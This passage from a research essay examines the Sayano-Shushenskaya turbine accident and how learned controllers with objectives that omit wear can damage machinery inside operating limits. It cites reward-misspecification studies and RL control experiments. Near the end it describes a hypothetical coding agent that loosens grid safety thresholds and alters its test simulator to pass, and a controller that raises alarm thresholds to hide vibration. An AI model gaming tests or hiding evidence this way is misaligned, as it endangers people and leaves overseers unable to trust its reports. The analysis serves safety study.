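A heavy steel cover sat above the runner, and 80 steel studs, each 8 centimeters thick, fastened its rim to a fixed ring. In this design the bearing that carried the weight of the rotating parts also stood on the cover, so the machine's vibration reached the studs. Erpenbeck says that fatigue calculations for such turbines largely ignored stationary bolts and that nobody was checking the bolts.

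Laboratory staff examined 49 of the studs after the accident and found fatigue cracks in 41. Two others had broken without fatigue, and six apparently had no nuts on them when the cover came off. Erpenbeck gives the figure as 41 of 80, but nobody appears to have reported on the condition of the other 31. Fedorov and Petrenya put the average fatigued area at about 65 percent of a stud's cross-section, which they take as a sign that the cracks had grown over time.

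When the studs failed, about 1,700 tonnes of machinery rose out of its pit, followed by high-pressure water. The flood cut off the plant's power. The gates at the top of the penstocks did not close automatically, and staff took more than an hour to close them by hand. The accident also destroyed Units 7 and 9. It killed 10 plant employees and 65 people who worked for maintenance contractors.

### The dispute over the cause

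Rostekhnadzor's report of October 3, 2009, concluded that heavy vibration had fatigued the studs until they failed. Erpenbeck and Hamill accept that the studs were weakened but doubt that fatigue alone explains why the machine lifted.

Hamill objects that the cover should have stayed in place even without studs. He estimates that water pressure pushed up on its outer ring with a force of about 2,000 tonnes. In operation, about 1,500 tonnes of machinery and 7,500 tonnes of water thrust on the runner pressed it down, so something must have removed the downward thrust before the cover lifted.

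He suggests that the unit suddenly lost its electrical load and the governor shut the vanes too fast. The water below the runner would have kept moving, leaving a pocket of vapor behind it, and then rushed back and struck the cover. The standard formula for such a blow, known as water hammer, gives the rise in pressure as a height of water:

ΔH = (a/g)·ΔV = (900/9.81) × 8.5 ≈ 780 meters

Here *a* is the speed of a pressure wave in meters per second, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *ΔV* is the change in the water's speed. Over the area of the cover, this gives an upward force of about 38,000 tonnes. Hamill estimates that 80 studs in perfect condition would have broken at about 23,000 tonnes. He calls his analysis speculative and the force an upper limit, but if he is right, new studs might not have saved Unit 2.

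The studs' remaining strength gives his objection some support. If all 74 studs with nuts had lost 65 percent of their cross-section and shared the load equally, they could still have held about 7,000 tonnes. Hamill estimates that an ordinary fast shutdown would push the cover's outer ring up with a force of only about 2,550 tonnes. But the studs probably did not share the load equally. Kolesnikov lists eight that had lost at least 90 percent of their cross-section, so the weakest could have broken first and shifted their load to the others.

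The seismic record also suggests that the studs broke in sequence. *The Symphony of Catastrophes*, published in Science First Hand, reports no sign of a hydraulic blow in recordings from a nearby seismic station. It describes small vibrations beginning 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose and links them to the first nuts breaking off. Hamill, however, thinks the undistorted rim of the cover suggests that all the studs failed together. He adds that the vanes had been forced outward, as a blow from below would do, and thinks it unlikely that fatigue broke the studs of Units 7 and 9 during the same accident.

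Erpenbeck considers an electrical trigger possible too, such as a short circuit in the generator or transformer. A sudden loss of load might also have let the rotor shift sideways and rub against the stationary part of the generator. Hamill rejects a short circuit as the cause of the damage to Units 7 and 9 because a short circuit would not have tilted their shafts.

Ten years later, Hamill wrote in *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* that he had found no published record of how fast the governor closed the vanes, the figure that would best test his idea. He also wrote that the authorities had withdrawn the official report a few months after releasing it. In 2015, the plant's owner, RusHydro, rejected a shock as the cause and continued to blame long-term vibration.

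Researchers also disagree about what caused the vibration. Kuznetsov and colleagues modeled the turbine, generator and speed governor as one closed loop and found that the loop itself could produce oscillations. If that happened in the real plant, the controller not only moved the unit into a rough zone but also helped produce the vibration. But this result comes from a model, and their simpler models did not show the effect. Tetelmin's *Необратимые перемещения плотины Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС как возможная причина аварии в августе 2009 года* instead attributes the worse vibration in late summer to movement of the dam and the temperature of the penstocks.

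If the fatigue explanation is right, the turbine failed from wear under permitted operation. In Hamill's explanation, wear contributed, but the main fault may have been a governor that someone had sped up so that the unit could follow demand more closely. Automatic load-following contributed to the failure in both explanations. An electrical fault could have happened without load-following, although the cracked studs would still have made the damage worse.

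### Warnings that people did not act on

Unit 2's vibration had been rising since spring. Kolesnikov writes that it was at 93 percent of the limit after the repair, when it should have been at 38 percent. He argues that the plant should have shut the unit down in April or May. Fatigue cracks in the studs had also been reported, but nobody fixed them.

Erpenbeck says that on the last night operators turned off vibration alarms that kept sounding. A vibration monitoring system installed on the unit in 2009 was out of service, and the plant had no automatic trip to stop a unit that vibrated too much. The rebuilt plant has such a trip, since its protection system includes vibration monitoring.

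According to Kolesnikov, the joint load controller took no account of each unit's vibration or physical condition, and the plant had no criteria for choosing the lead unit or for how long it should lead. Once people had put the unit least able to bear the work first, the controller could therefore give it the most work. The turbine's manufacturer had not approved the control algorithm.

In 2014 a Russian court convicted seven managers and employees of safety violations. *In Khakassia sentence passed in Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP accident*, from the Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation, gives the case against each. The chief engineer kept the unit running although he knew its vibration was over the limit, and two monitoring staff deliberately rated its vibration as better than it was so that the unit could stay in use.

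### Comparison with Stuxnet

Gradual damage can cause a sudden accident when the damaged part is holding back something dangerous. The damage to the studs was cumulative, as Langner believes the damage from Stuxnet's pressure attack was meant to be, but the failure took seconds and killed people who had no part in deciding the unit's load.

Stuxnet's commands were permitted only in the sense that the frequency converters at Natanz accepted a speed far above the one intended for the rotors. Unit 2's output that night stayed below the forbidden zone, so a limit on output could not have revealed the problem. Vibration did exceed its limit, but nothing connected that limit to the controller.

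The harm depended on the machine's operating state, as it did in the pressure attack, but demand on the grid, rather than anyone's choice, determined when Unit 2 entered the rough zone.

The clearest difference from Natanz is that there is no evidence that anyone falsified the sensor readings at Sayano-Shushenskaya. The monitoring staff's dishonest ratings misrepresented what the measurements meant, but the measurements still showed a machine far over its limit, and Erpenbeck says people could feel the shaking in the parking lot. Better attention to the screens might have saved the plant, whereas it would not have helped at Natanz during the pressure attack.

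The joint load controller and the governor were conventional, not learned. The accident shows that a controller can help wear out a machine while doing its assigned job, if that job doesn't account for the machine's condition. It can't be used to estimate how often this would happen under learned control, and because the turbine was poorly maintained, it is weak evidence even of how often this happens under conventional control.

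## Why an optimizer can find damaging operation inside the limits

Fatigue, which cracked the studs at Sayano-Shushenskaya, comes from repeated loads that are each too small to break a part, so a controller can cause it without crossing an operating limit. Arguing that an optimizer might do this systematically requires a way to count the damage and assumptions about what the optimizer gains by causing it.

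### Adding up fatigue damage

Engineers usually count fatigue damage with Miner's rule, which adds up the fractions of a part's life that its load cycles have used:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

Here *nᵢ* is the number of cycles so far at one stress level, and *Nᵢ* is the number that would break the part at that level alone. Engineers expect failure when D is near 1. Suppose a part would survive 1,000,000 cycles at one stress and 400,000 at a higher one. After 300,000 cycles at the lower stress and 200,000 at the higher, D is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and about a fifth of the part's life remains.

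Fatigue life depends steeply on stress. If *N* falls with the fifth power of stress, 20 percent more stress shortens life by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, as in the example. Some metals also have a fatigue limit, a stress below which repeated loads do no fatigue damage. A modest change in how a machine runs can therefore have a large effect on its fatigue life or none.

Palmgren proposed the rule for ball bearings in 1924. Designers still use it far more than any other, according to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019), although its errors are well known. It assumes that a cycle does the same damage whatever came before it. But in metals, high loads followed by low ones usually break a part before D reaches 1, while the opposite order lets it last longer. *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, a NASA report by Manson and Halford,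 says the rule's predictions often err on the unsafe side. The engineering website eFatigue puts the usual value of D at failure between 0.3 and 1.

Composite materials behave differently again. *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) describes early failures in an impact-damaged woven laminate when low loads were followed by high ones. *Spectrum Fatigue Lifetime and Residual Strength for Fiberglass Laminates* (Wahl, Mandell and Samborsky, 2002) reports more than 1,100 tests on a material for wind turbine blades. The order of the loads made no significant difference, yet many specimens lasted only 10 to 20 percent as long as the rule predicted. Wahl and colleagues also note that a single very large load can break a part while adding almost nothing to D.

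These errors make it harder to include wear in a controller's objective, because a wear estimate that is accurate for a plant's usual pattern of loads may be wrong once a new controller changes that pattern.

### Three conditions

An optimizer will tend to wear out a machine inside its limits if three things are true:

1. The damaging regime lies within the actions that the controller may take.
2. Measured performance improves there.
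3. The objective does not register the damage.

An optimizer can't always find damaging operation inside its limits. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (2026) simulates power swings, of the kind that nearby AI data centers might cause, in two generating units at the Grand Coulee dam. The simulated stress in the shafts stayed below the fatigue limit, with safety factors of 5.9 and 3.8. A controller that could produce only swings like these could not fatigue the shafts, whatever its objective.

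The second condition fails when the most rewarded way to run a machine also damages it least. *Including Lifetime Hydraulic Turbine Cost into Short-Term Hybrid Scheduling* (Kong, Iliev and Skjelbred, 2024) estimates that running a 45-megawatt hydraulic turbine at 21 megawatts for a week does about 1 percent of the damage needed to destroy its runner. A week at 36 megawatts, near the turbine's best efficiency, does about 0.001 percent. An objective that rewarded only efficient use of water would therefore protect the runner by accident, but the protection would disappear if the grid began paying more for a different power output.

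The third condition can arise in several ways. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty objectives into those that give the right concerns the wrong weights, those that use a poor stand-in for a concern, and those that measure a concern over too narrow a domain. Each kind of fault can make an objective understate wear. An engineer may give wear too little weight, or none. The objective may use the number of starts to measure wear when most of it comes from running at part load. Or it may include only damage that occurs within a training run that ends long before anything breaks.

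Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose objective contains only some of the attributes its owner values. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. Suppose the objective omits the remaining life of a machine. If that life were still above its minimum, the robot could trade a little of it for a little more of something in its objective, so it would not yet have reached the state that scores best on that objective.

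This proof assumes that giving up any attribute always allows more of the others. This strong version of the second condition often fails for real machinery. For example, increasing a turbine's vibration does not usually increase its electricity output.

Another theorem gives conditions under which the owner must eventually end up worse off than at the start. One condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The strength of the studs that hold down a turbine cover can fall that far, but the life of a cheap seal probably can't, since the owner can replace the seal and keep the profit.

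### A turbine example

In an illustrative example, a turbine part survives 20,000 crossings of a rough zone and costs $2,000,000 to replace, so each crossing causes $100 of wear. Each crossing also earns $30 by letting the plant follow demand more closely.

At two crossings a day, the part lasts 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If an optimizer's objective includes only the $30 from each crossing, nothing in that objective limits it to two a day. If there is demand for 40 such crossings a day, it makes all 40 and earns $1,200 a day instead of $60. The part then lasts 500 days. The crossings earn $600,000 in that time, and a new part costs the owner $2,000,000.

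Subtracting $100 for wear from the objective at each crossing changes the score per crossing to 30 − 100 = −70. The optimizer then avoids crossings unless one earns more than $100, perhaps during a power shortage. It also drops the original two crossings a day, which had been losing money all along, but so slowly that nobody would have had much reason to look.

The price of wear does not have to be exact. Any price above $30 per crossing stops the ordinary crossings, which would be worth making only if the part could survive more than about 67,000 of them. Setting the price too low does more harm. If the part failed at D = 0.3, it would survive only 6,000 crossings, and each would cost about $333. An optimizer that priced them at $100 would still accept crossings that earned between $100 and $333, and would lose money on each one.

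Skalse and colleagues would call the original objective "hackable" because it ranks three crossings a day above two, even when three are worse for the owner. They published two theorems about such objectives in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates them. If a controller can choose from a continuous range of policies, an objective is safe from such reversals only if it ranks every policy as the owner would or gives them all the same score. If the controller chooses from a finite list, other safe objectives generally exist.

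A reversal may still be trivial. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) stresses that calling an objective hackable does not settle whether the policy it produces is harmful. Going from two crossings to three costs this owner $70 a day. The serious loss comes from going to 40, which is possible only if demand and the controller's authority allow it.

Kong and colleagues put a price on wear in SHOP, a conventional scheduling program that many Nordic hydropower producers use every day. They simulated a week at a planned hydro and solar project in West Africa and charged about $12 per megawatt-hour for running a turbine between 17 and 27 megawatts, where fatigue is worst. On Sunday, the program moved one unit out of that range for the middle of the day and kept a unit at another plant running to make up the power. Net revenue for the week hardly changed.

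They then required the same unit to keep 20 megawatts in reserve, which capped its output at 25 megawatts, inside the damaging zone. The program ran it there whenever the market price was high enough to cover the cost of wear, and for two evening hours when solar power had gone and the plants had to meet demand. Pricing wear therefore allows some damage, depending on the price. The $12 figure assumes that a week at 21 megawatts does about 0.3 percent of the damage needed to destroy the runner. Kong and colleagues also give a figure of 1 percent, which would raise the price to about $38.

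### Costs that arrive late

An objective can include a penalty for damage, but the penalty may have almost no weight if the damage comes late, because the discount factor in reinforcement learning reduces the weight of later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.999 and one-minute steps, a penalty a day away keeps 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24 percent, of its weight, and a penalty a week away keeps about 0.004 percent.

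Suppose the turbine's objective charged the full $2,000,000 when the part failed. A week before failure, the discounted charge would be about $83. When the part was new, 500 days before failure, it would be practically zero, and the $30 from the next crossing would determine the controller's choice.

A discount factor much closer to 1 would help, but it would have to be about 0.999999 to keep half the weight of a cost 500 days away. Training would also have to simulate the whole 500 days, or 720,000 steps, to include a single failure.

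Charging for damage as it happens is simpler. If the objective subtracts $100 at each crossing, the cost arrives in the same step as the $30, so discounting no longer matters. Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020) did something similar in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, using a simulated electric motor with a wearing shaft. Every hundredth of a second, a model predicted how long the shaft would last if the present voltage continued. The reward penalized any gap between that prediction and the remaining life they wanted.

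In the simulation by Jha and colleagues, the shaft wore out after 3.4 seconds at full voltage, and the learned policy extended its life to roughly the intended 9 seconds. They used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a penalty applied only at failure, 900 steps away, would have had about 10⁻²⁰ of its full weight at the start. The method depends on a model of the wear. They assumed a simple one with known constants, and they acknowledge that usable models of remaining life are rare.

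### Timing without a trigger

Stuxnet's programmers had to write code that made the pressure attack wait for the right combination of conditions. Even without such code, a learned controller can cause harm only under certain conditions, because its policy chooses every action, harmful or not, based on the state of the plant.

The turbine controller might hold its output steady for weeks while demand is flat, then cross the rough zone 40 times in a day when demand hovers near the zone's edge. Engineers who tested it only under flat demand would find nothing wrong. A hidden trigger would be hard to detect for the same reason, although nobody planted this behavior.

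Stuxnet's attackers chose conditions that suited both damage and disguise, whereas a misspecified policy acts when the reward is highest, which may not be when the machine is most vulnerable. If the controller receives no measurement related to crack growth, it can time its crossings to the cracks only by coincidence.

Conventional controllers, such as those at Sayano-Shushenskaya, also respond to the state of the plant, but an engineer can read their rules and work out when they will act. A learned policy may depend on dozens of measurements in ways that nobody wrote down, which makes it harder to predict when it will cause harm.

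### Conventional optimizers leave out wear too

The argument also applies to controllers that do not learn. *Performance Assessment of Linear Models of Hydropower Plants* (2021) explains that the ordinary governors and frequency controls of hydropower plants ignore the wear that regulation causes because they contain no model of mechanical loads. Similarly, *Unit Commitment Considering the Impact of Deep Cycling* (2020) says that the software that decides which power stations should run leaves out the extra cost of running coal plants below their economic minimum output.

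*Operation-Related Maintenance and Reinvestment Costs for Hydropower Scheduling* (Eggen, 2022) reports that hydropower scheduling programs usually include a cost for starting and stopping a unit but not for running it at low output. When electricity prices are low, a program may therefore keep a unit running at part load to avoid the cost of stopping and restarting it.

How much this matters depends on the machine. In Eggen's worked example, one extra stop and start costs 471 euros, and an hour at part load costs 14 euros. A unit could therefore run at part load for about 33 hours before the wear cost more than the start it avoided, so the program's choice would often be right. But Kong and colleagues' price implies that an hour at 21 megawatts costs about $254, so two hours on that turbine would cost roughly as much as Eggen's start.

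Both sets of figures are uncertain. Eggen assumes that an hour at part load ages a turbine as much as three normal hours, and says the main challenge is finding good estimates. The example also assumes that a start and stop ages the turbine by 15 hours, which matches the figure in Energiforsk's *Loads on a Kaplan runner during steady and transient operations*.

If conventional optimizers have the same flaw, a learned controller is more dangerous only if it searches more widely or fewer people check what it finds. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the risk from a faulty objective grows with the ability of the system pursuing it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they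 want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe.

The result applies poorly to a single turbine. It assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives the agent no information about the others, whereas an engineer who has measured fatigue at 20 megawatts knows a good deal about fatigue at 21. Random behavior can also wear heavy machinery, since a controller that changed a turbine's load at random would cross the rough zone constantly.

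Marklund and colleagues also make a more applicable point, that designers can usually correct an objective to exclude a failure they have identified but can't list every failure in advance. Eggen's scheduling programs are a small example, because putting a price on starts makes part load, which has no price, more attractive. The turbine's owner could meet the same problem after putting a price on crossing the rough zone, if the optimizer began holding the unit inside the zone to avoid the price of leaving it.

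### Blindness and concealment

A saboteur and a misspecified controller might both cross the rough zone 40 times a day, but the controller would stop as soon as crossings earned nothing, while the saboteur would accept lower earnings to do more damage. Marklund and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, saying that an agent that maximized the exact opposite of what its designers wanted would typically produce far worse outcomes than one with a faulty objective.

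Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish a worst case, in which a robot destroys a great deal of what the owner values for a tiny gain in its own objective, from an "efficient" robot, which reduces an attribute missing from its objective only as far as doing so benefits that objective. But efficiency is an assumption. If two ways of running the turbine earn the same and one is much rougher, an objective that ignores wear does not favor the gentler one, and training might settle on either.

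A learned controller that damages equipment will not necessarily hide the damage. If its objective does not include damage, the controller does not take it into account, and false vibration readings would not raise its score. Stuxnet's developers, by contrast, knew about the damage from their pressure attack and set out to conceal it.

A blind controller can still make damage harder to see. Ahmed, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a controller to move fuel among six tanks in a simulated cargo plane while one engine deteriorated. It kept the plane better balanced than leaving the valves all open or all closed. The controller's actions had no effect on how fast the engine deteriorated, and its reward included nothing for slowing the deterioration. In a real plant, such compensation could remove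 an early symptom that staff would otherwise have noticed, though the underlying measurements would still be available.

Real concealment raises an optimizer's score when the objective rewards the absence of evidence of a problem. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It scores higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a major blackout.

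In this hypothetical example, the owner might try to fix the turbine's objective by adding a penalty for each vibration alarm. A controller that can change only the turbine's output would have to reduce the alarms by running the turbine differently, most likely more smoothly. But if it can also change the alarm threshold, it can score well more easily by raising the threshold, and the vibration can continue unreported.

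## Experiments with learned controllers whose objectives omit wear

Researchers often train controllers on objectives that omit wear. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, trained a controller for a simulated chemical plant and rewarded it only for keeping measurements close to their setpoints. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a heating controller for comfort and low energy use, then ran it in a real house, where it kept the rooms within the comfort limits. Neither objective penalized wear on valves or the compressor.

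To learn what omitting wear from a controller's objective does, researchers have to measure wear or something that causes it. The easiest cause to measure is how often the controller changes its commands.

### Rapid switching

A learned controller may change its action at every step even though the plant has hardly changed. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, call this action oscillation. They measure it by the average share of steps at which the action differs from the one before:

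ξ = steps with a changed action / all steps

A controller that switches a pump on or off at every step scores 1, and one that never switches it scores 0. This score works well for on-off equipment, but it counts a slight valve adjustment the same as a full stroke.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, devised a measure for commands that vary continuously. It splits the command signal into its component frequencies and weights each frequency by its amplitude:

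Sm = (2 / (n·fs)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ

Here *Mᵢ* is the amplitude at frequency *fᵢ*, *n* is the number of frequencies and *fs* is the sampling rate. Large, fast swings give a high score. Scores for different machines may not be comparable.

Oscillation can arise even in a very simple task. Mysore and colleagues trained controllers to move a number to a target, with no noise and no complicated physics. The ideal action was the difference between the number and the target. The controllers instead learned to push almost as hard as they could in one direction, overshoot and push back. Mysore and colleagues suspect that this pattern forms early in training and that later training does not correct it.

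Chen and colleagues attribute unsteady control to noisy observations, to the complexity of neural networks, which can turn a slight difference in input into a different action, and to training methods that reward varied actions. Mysore and colleagues, however, found that such methods seemed to produce smoother controllers. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues' controllers chose from a short list of actions, while Mysore and colleagues' set continuous values.

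Mysore and colleagues also tested for oscillation on a real four-rotor drone, whose controller turned the pilot's commands into motor signals. They compared an ordinary PID controller, an earlier learned controller called Neuroflight, and ten controllers they had trained with two extra penalties. One penalty discouraged changes of action from one step to the next, and the other discouraged different responses to nearly identical states.

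| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) | Sm × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Trained with both penalties (average) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Neuroflight, a learned drone controller, followed the pilot about as accurately as the PID controller but drew 2.8 times the current. Its control signals oscillated, which could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. The controllers that Mysore and colleagues trained drew almost 80 percent less current than Neuroflight, though they followed the pilot less closely. Mysore and colleagues say the motors also heated and wore less, but their results table gives current but not temperature or wear, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

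The drone is not a clean test of omitting smoothness from the objective, because Neuroflight's designers had put a lot of work into rewarding smooth control. An objective that includes smoothness can still produce a rough controller, since Neuroflight's Sm score was about 11 times the PID controller's in simulation and even higher on the real drone. Mysore and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with simulated controllers rewarded only for tracking. Adding the two penalties gave similar accuracy with less than 20 percent of peak motor use.

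Engineers often smooth a conventional controller's output with a filter. Filtering was unreliable with learned controllers, and in the simple target task one type of filter caused a complete loss of control. Penalties during training can also impair control. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Mysore and colleagues' method can smooth so heavily that a controller can no longer make movements the task requires. Smooth commands also don't guarantee low wear, since a controller could smoothly hold a turbine in its rough zone.

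### Simulated plants with fatigue

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, built a simulated plant in which saving energy increases wear. Their Industrial Benchmark, developed largely at Siemens, does not copy any particular machine but draws on experience with gas and wind turbines. The controller adjusts three settings called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. It cannot change the load *p*, which stands for something like the demand on a power station. Its reward at each step is

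r = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

Consumption depends mainly on an operating cost, which rises with velocity *v* and gain *g*. Basic fatigue falls as they rise, and cannot go below zero:

operating cost = exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g)/100)

basic fatigue = 30,000/(5v + 100) − 0.01g²

With load, velocity and gain all at 50, the operating cost is about 70 and basic fatigue is about 61. Reducing velocity and gain to zero cuts the operating cost to about 2.7 but raises basic fatigue to 300. An objective that counted only consumption would reward this change.

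The plant also has a hidden source of fatigue. If the controller runs the plant badly for long enough, an internal variable that the controller cannot observe passes a threshold and begins to grow by 10 percent a step, which can nearly triple fatigue. In a 200-step demonstration with random actions, this growth began after about 90 steps and then dominated the reward.

Hein and colleagues wrote the conflict between energy and wear into the benchmark's formulas, so the benchmark can show how controllers respond to such a conflict but not how common such conflicts are in real plants. The 2023 paper *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* describes a policy trained so that users could change the weights in its objective afterward. A heavier weight on fatigue made fatigue fall more steeply, but consumption rose.

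Gu used the benchmark for a different task, bringing an output to 70 and holding it there. Gu warns that an objective with only the tracking error encourages "bang-bang" control, which flips between extremes, because it does not penalize effort. Gu therefore added small penalties for consumption and fatigue. One of the three training algorithms still produced a bang-bang controller.

Gu trained each algorithm 50 times from scratch. With two of them, some runs solved the task and others got stuck with very poor scores, although only the random starting conditions differed. In one failed run the controller drove the output to 100. Engineers therefore need to test the particular policy they plan to install, because one good training run does not guarantee that another run of the same procedure will also be good.

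The best controllers in Gu's experiment turned the gain down as far as it would go. By Hein and colleagues' formulas, lower gain saves energy but increases fatigue. Gu judged the controllers by a combined score that weighted energy and fatigue equally, whereas the original reward weights fatigue three times as heavily as energy. The best controllers' settings may therefore have worn the simulated plant faster than the ordinary PID controller did, despite scoring better.

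The motor controller that Jha and colleagues trained to reach a chosen lifetime needs a similar caution. In their model, wear grows in proportion to shaft speed:

new wear = old wear + 0.1 × speed × 0.01 seconds

The shaft therefore fails after the same total rotation however the controller runs it, and it lasted longer only because it turned more slowly. The baseline was also a motor at full voltage rather than a controller trained without the wear term, so the experiment does not measure the effect of leaving wear out of the objective.

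### Heat pumps

Repeated starts are a main cause of compressor wear in heat pumps. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, trained two controllers for a simulated house. The objective counted discomfort, the cost of electricity and €0.0133 for each start, which is the cost of a €2,000 compressor spread over 150,000 starts. The controllers differed only in their training algorithm. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives a bonus for varied actions, and the other used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with no comparable bonus.

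| Controller | Starts per day, peak heating period | Starts per day, typical period |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in conventional controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

Including wear in an objective does not ensure that training produces a policy that limits wear. PPO started the compressor up to four times as often as the conventional controller, although PPO's objective included a charge for every start. The charge came to only about 6 cents a day in the peak period, and PPO kept the compressor off 61 percent of the time.

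SAC avoided starts by never switching the compressor off. But the simulation counted any command above 0.1 percent of capacity as running, which Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey acknowledge was lenient. A real variable-speed compressor needs at least 10 to 20 percent of capacity to run steadily. In the typical period SAC's average command was 9.8 percent, so real equipment would probably have had to stop and start.

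Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey also calculate that SAC saved €0.20 of wear over the two peak weeks for €0.10 of extra electricity. But they report that the conventional controller used only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours in those weeks, far too little to heat a house in winter. The energy and electricity cost figures are probably per square meter of floor, in which case the extra electricity would cost many times more than the wear it prevented.

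Even PPO's extra starts might do little harm. At 4.29 starts a day, a compressor would take about 96 years to reach 150,000, so something else would probably wear it out first. A controller that started it every half hour, the fastest rate the simulation's 15-minute steps allow, would reach that number in under nine years. The experiment did not include a controller trained without the wear penalty, so it is unclear whether omitting wear would have led to starts nearly that frequent.

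### Batteries

A battery-charging experiment comes closer to testing the omission of wear, although it left wear out of the simulator rather than the reward. *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Approach for Degradation-Aware Long-Term Charging Optimization in Batteries* (2025) describes a controller that kept raising the charging current when the simulation lacked a model of capacity and aging. When the simulation included aging, the controller reduced the current as the battery grew older over 100 charging cycles.

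At any single step, it is hard to compare the owner's benefit from charging a battery with the wear it causes, because damage depends on how deeply the battery discharges before it recharges, which is known only once the cycle is complete. Deep cycles do disproportionately more damage. Engineers use an algorithm called rainflow counting to find the cycles in a record of the battery's charge. For example, if a battery drops from 80 percent to 20 percent with a brief recharge on the way, the algorithm separates one deep cycle from a small one inside it.

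Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler reward that discouraged deep cycles at every step, then measured the damage with full rainflow counting. Their simulated batteries had to absorb or supply as much of the power the grid requested as they physically could, so the controller decided only how to divide the work among them. It consistently caused less damage than simpler scheduling rules, even though the fleet delivered the same service in both cases.

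### Wind turbines and a vibrating cylinder

The most direct comparison of objectives with and without wear comes from a simulation of three wind turbines in a row. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air behind it. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past the others, which raises total output but also changes the loads on their blades.

In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained one group of controllers only to raise power. They trained three other groups with a penalty if fatigue loads at the blade roots rose more than 10, 20 or 30 percent above the highest load under conventional control. A neural network estimated the loads from wind conditions and the direction each turbine faced.

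All the controllers produced more power than conventional control. The ones trained only for power generally increased the fatigue load on the second turbine and reduced it on the first. Omitting wear from the objective therefore shifted some wear to the second turbine, and the new controller would have seemed to cause less wear to anyone who inspected only the first. The 20 and 30 percent limits reduced the extra load. The controllers with the 10 percent limit stayed close to it and sometimes exceeded it in wind conditions not included in their training.

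These limits also allow considerable wear, because the penalty is zero until the load passes the limit. Fatigue life depends so steeply on stress that a lasting 20 percent increase in stress could more than halve it. The load estimates use ten-minute averages, so they may miss damage from turning the turbines back and forth quickly. Åstrand and colleagues tested one set of controllers at each limit, in one simulated wind pattern lasting 50 minutes, and call for tests in more conditions.

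*WFCRL* (2025), a set of simulated wind farms for comparing learned controllers, protects against wear by penalizing loads on the blades and limiting how much time each turbine spends moving its actuators. One of its two simulators cannot calculate structural loads, so the penalty there uses turbulence and uneven wind speeds instead.

Learned control can also reduce a damaging load on real equipment. Sababha, Font and Daqaq (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action*, mounted a metal cylinder on springs in a water channel, where swirling water made it vibrate. Similar vibration fatigues offshore pipes and heat-exchanger tubes. A controller rotated the cylinder back and forth, and its reward was the negative of the cylinder's displacement. It reduced the vibration by up to 80 percent. When its inputs included its own recent actions, which helped it allow for the motor's delay, the reduction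 exceeded 95 percent.

This shows that an objective can protect equipment when it includes the right measurement. But the reward did not penalize heavy use of the motor, and the more successful policy rotated the cylinder at a higher frequency, so protecting the cylinder may have worn the motor faster.

These experiments show that leaving wear out of the objective can increase damaging loads in simulators, and the drone experiment shows how harmful rough control can be in a small machine. They do not show how often a large plant would suffer damage before someone noticed. That depends on how many plants use such objectives, how often staff inspect vulnerable parts and whether anyone acts on the readings. The 50-minute simulation and the two-week heat pump simulation provide no information about any of these factors.

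### Whether more capable controllers do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether a faulty objective does more harm as controllers become more capable, a claim Marklund and colleagues later made. They built nine faulty objectives in four simulations, covering road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar and an Atari game. They trained controllers on each one and scored them on the true objective.

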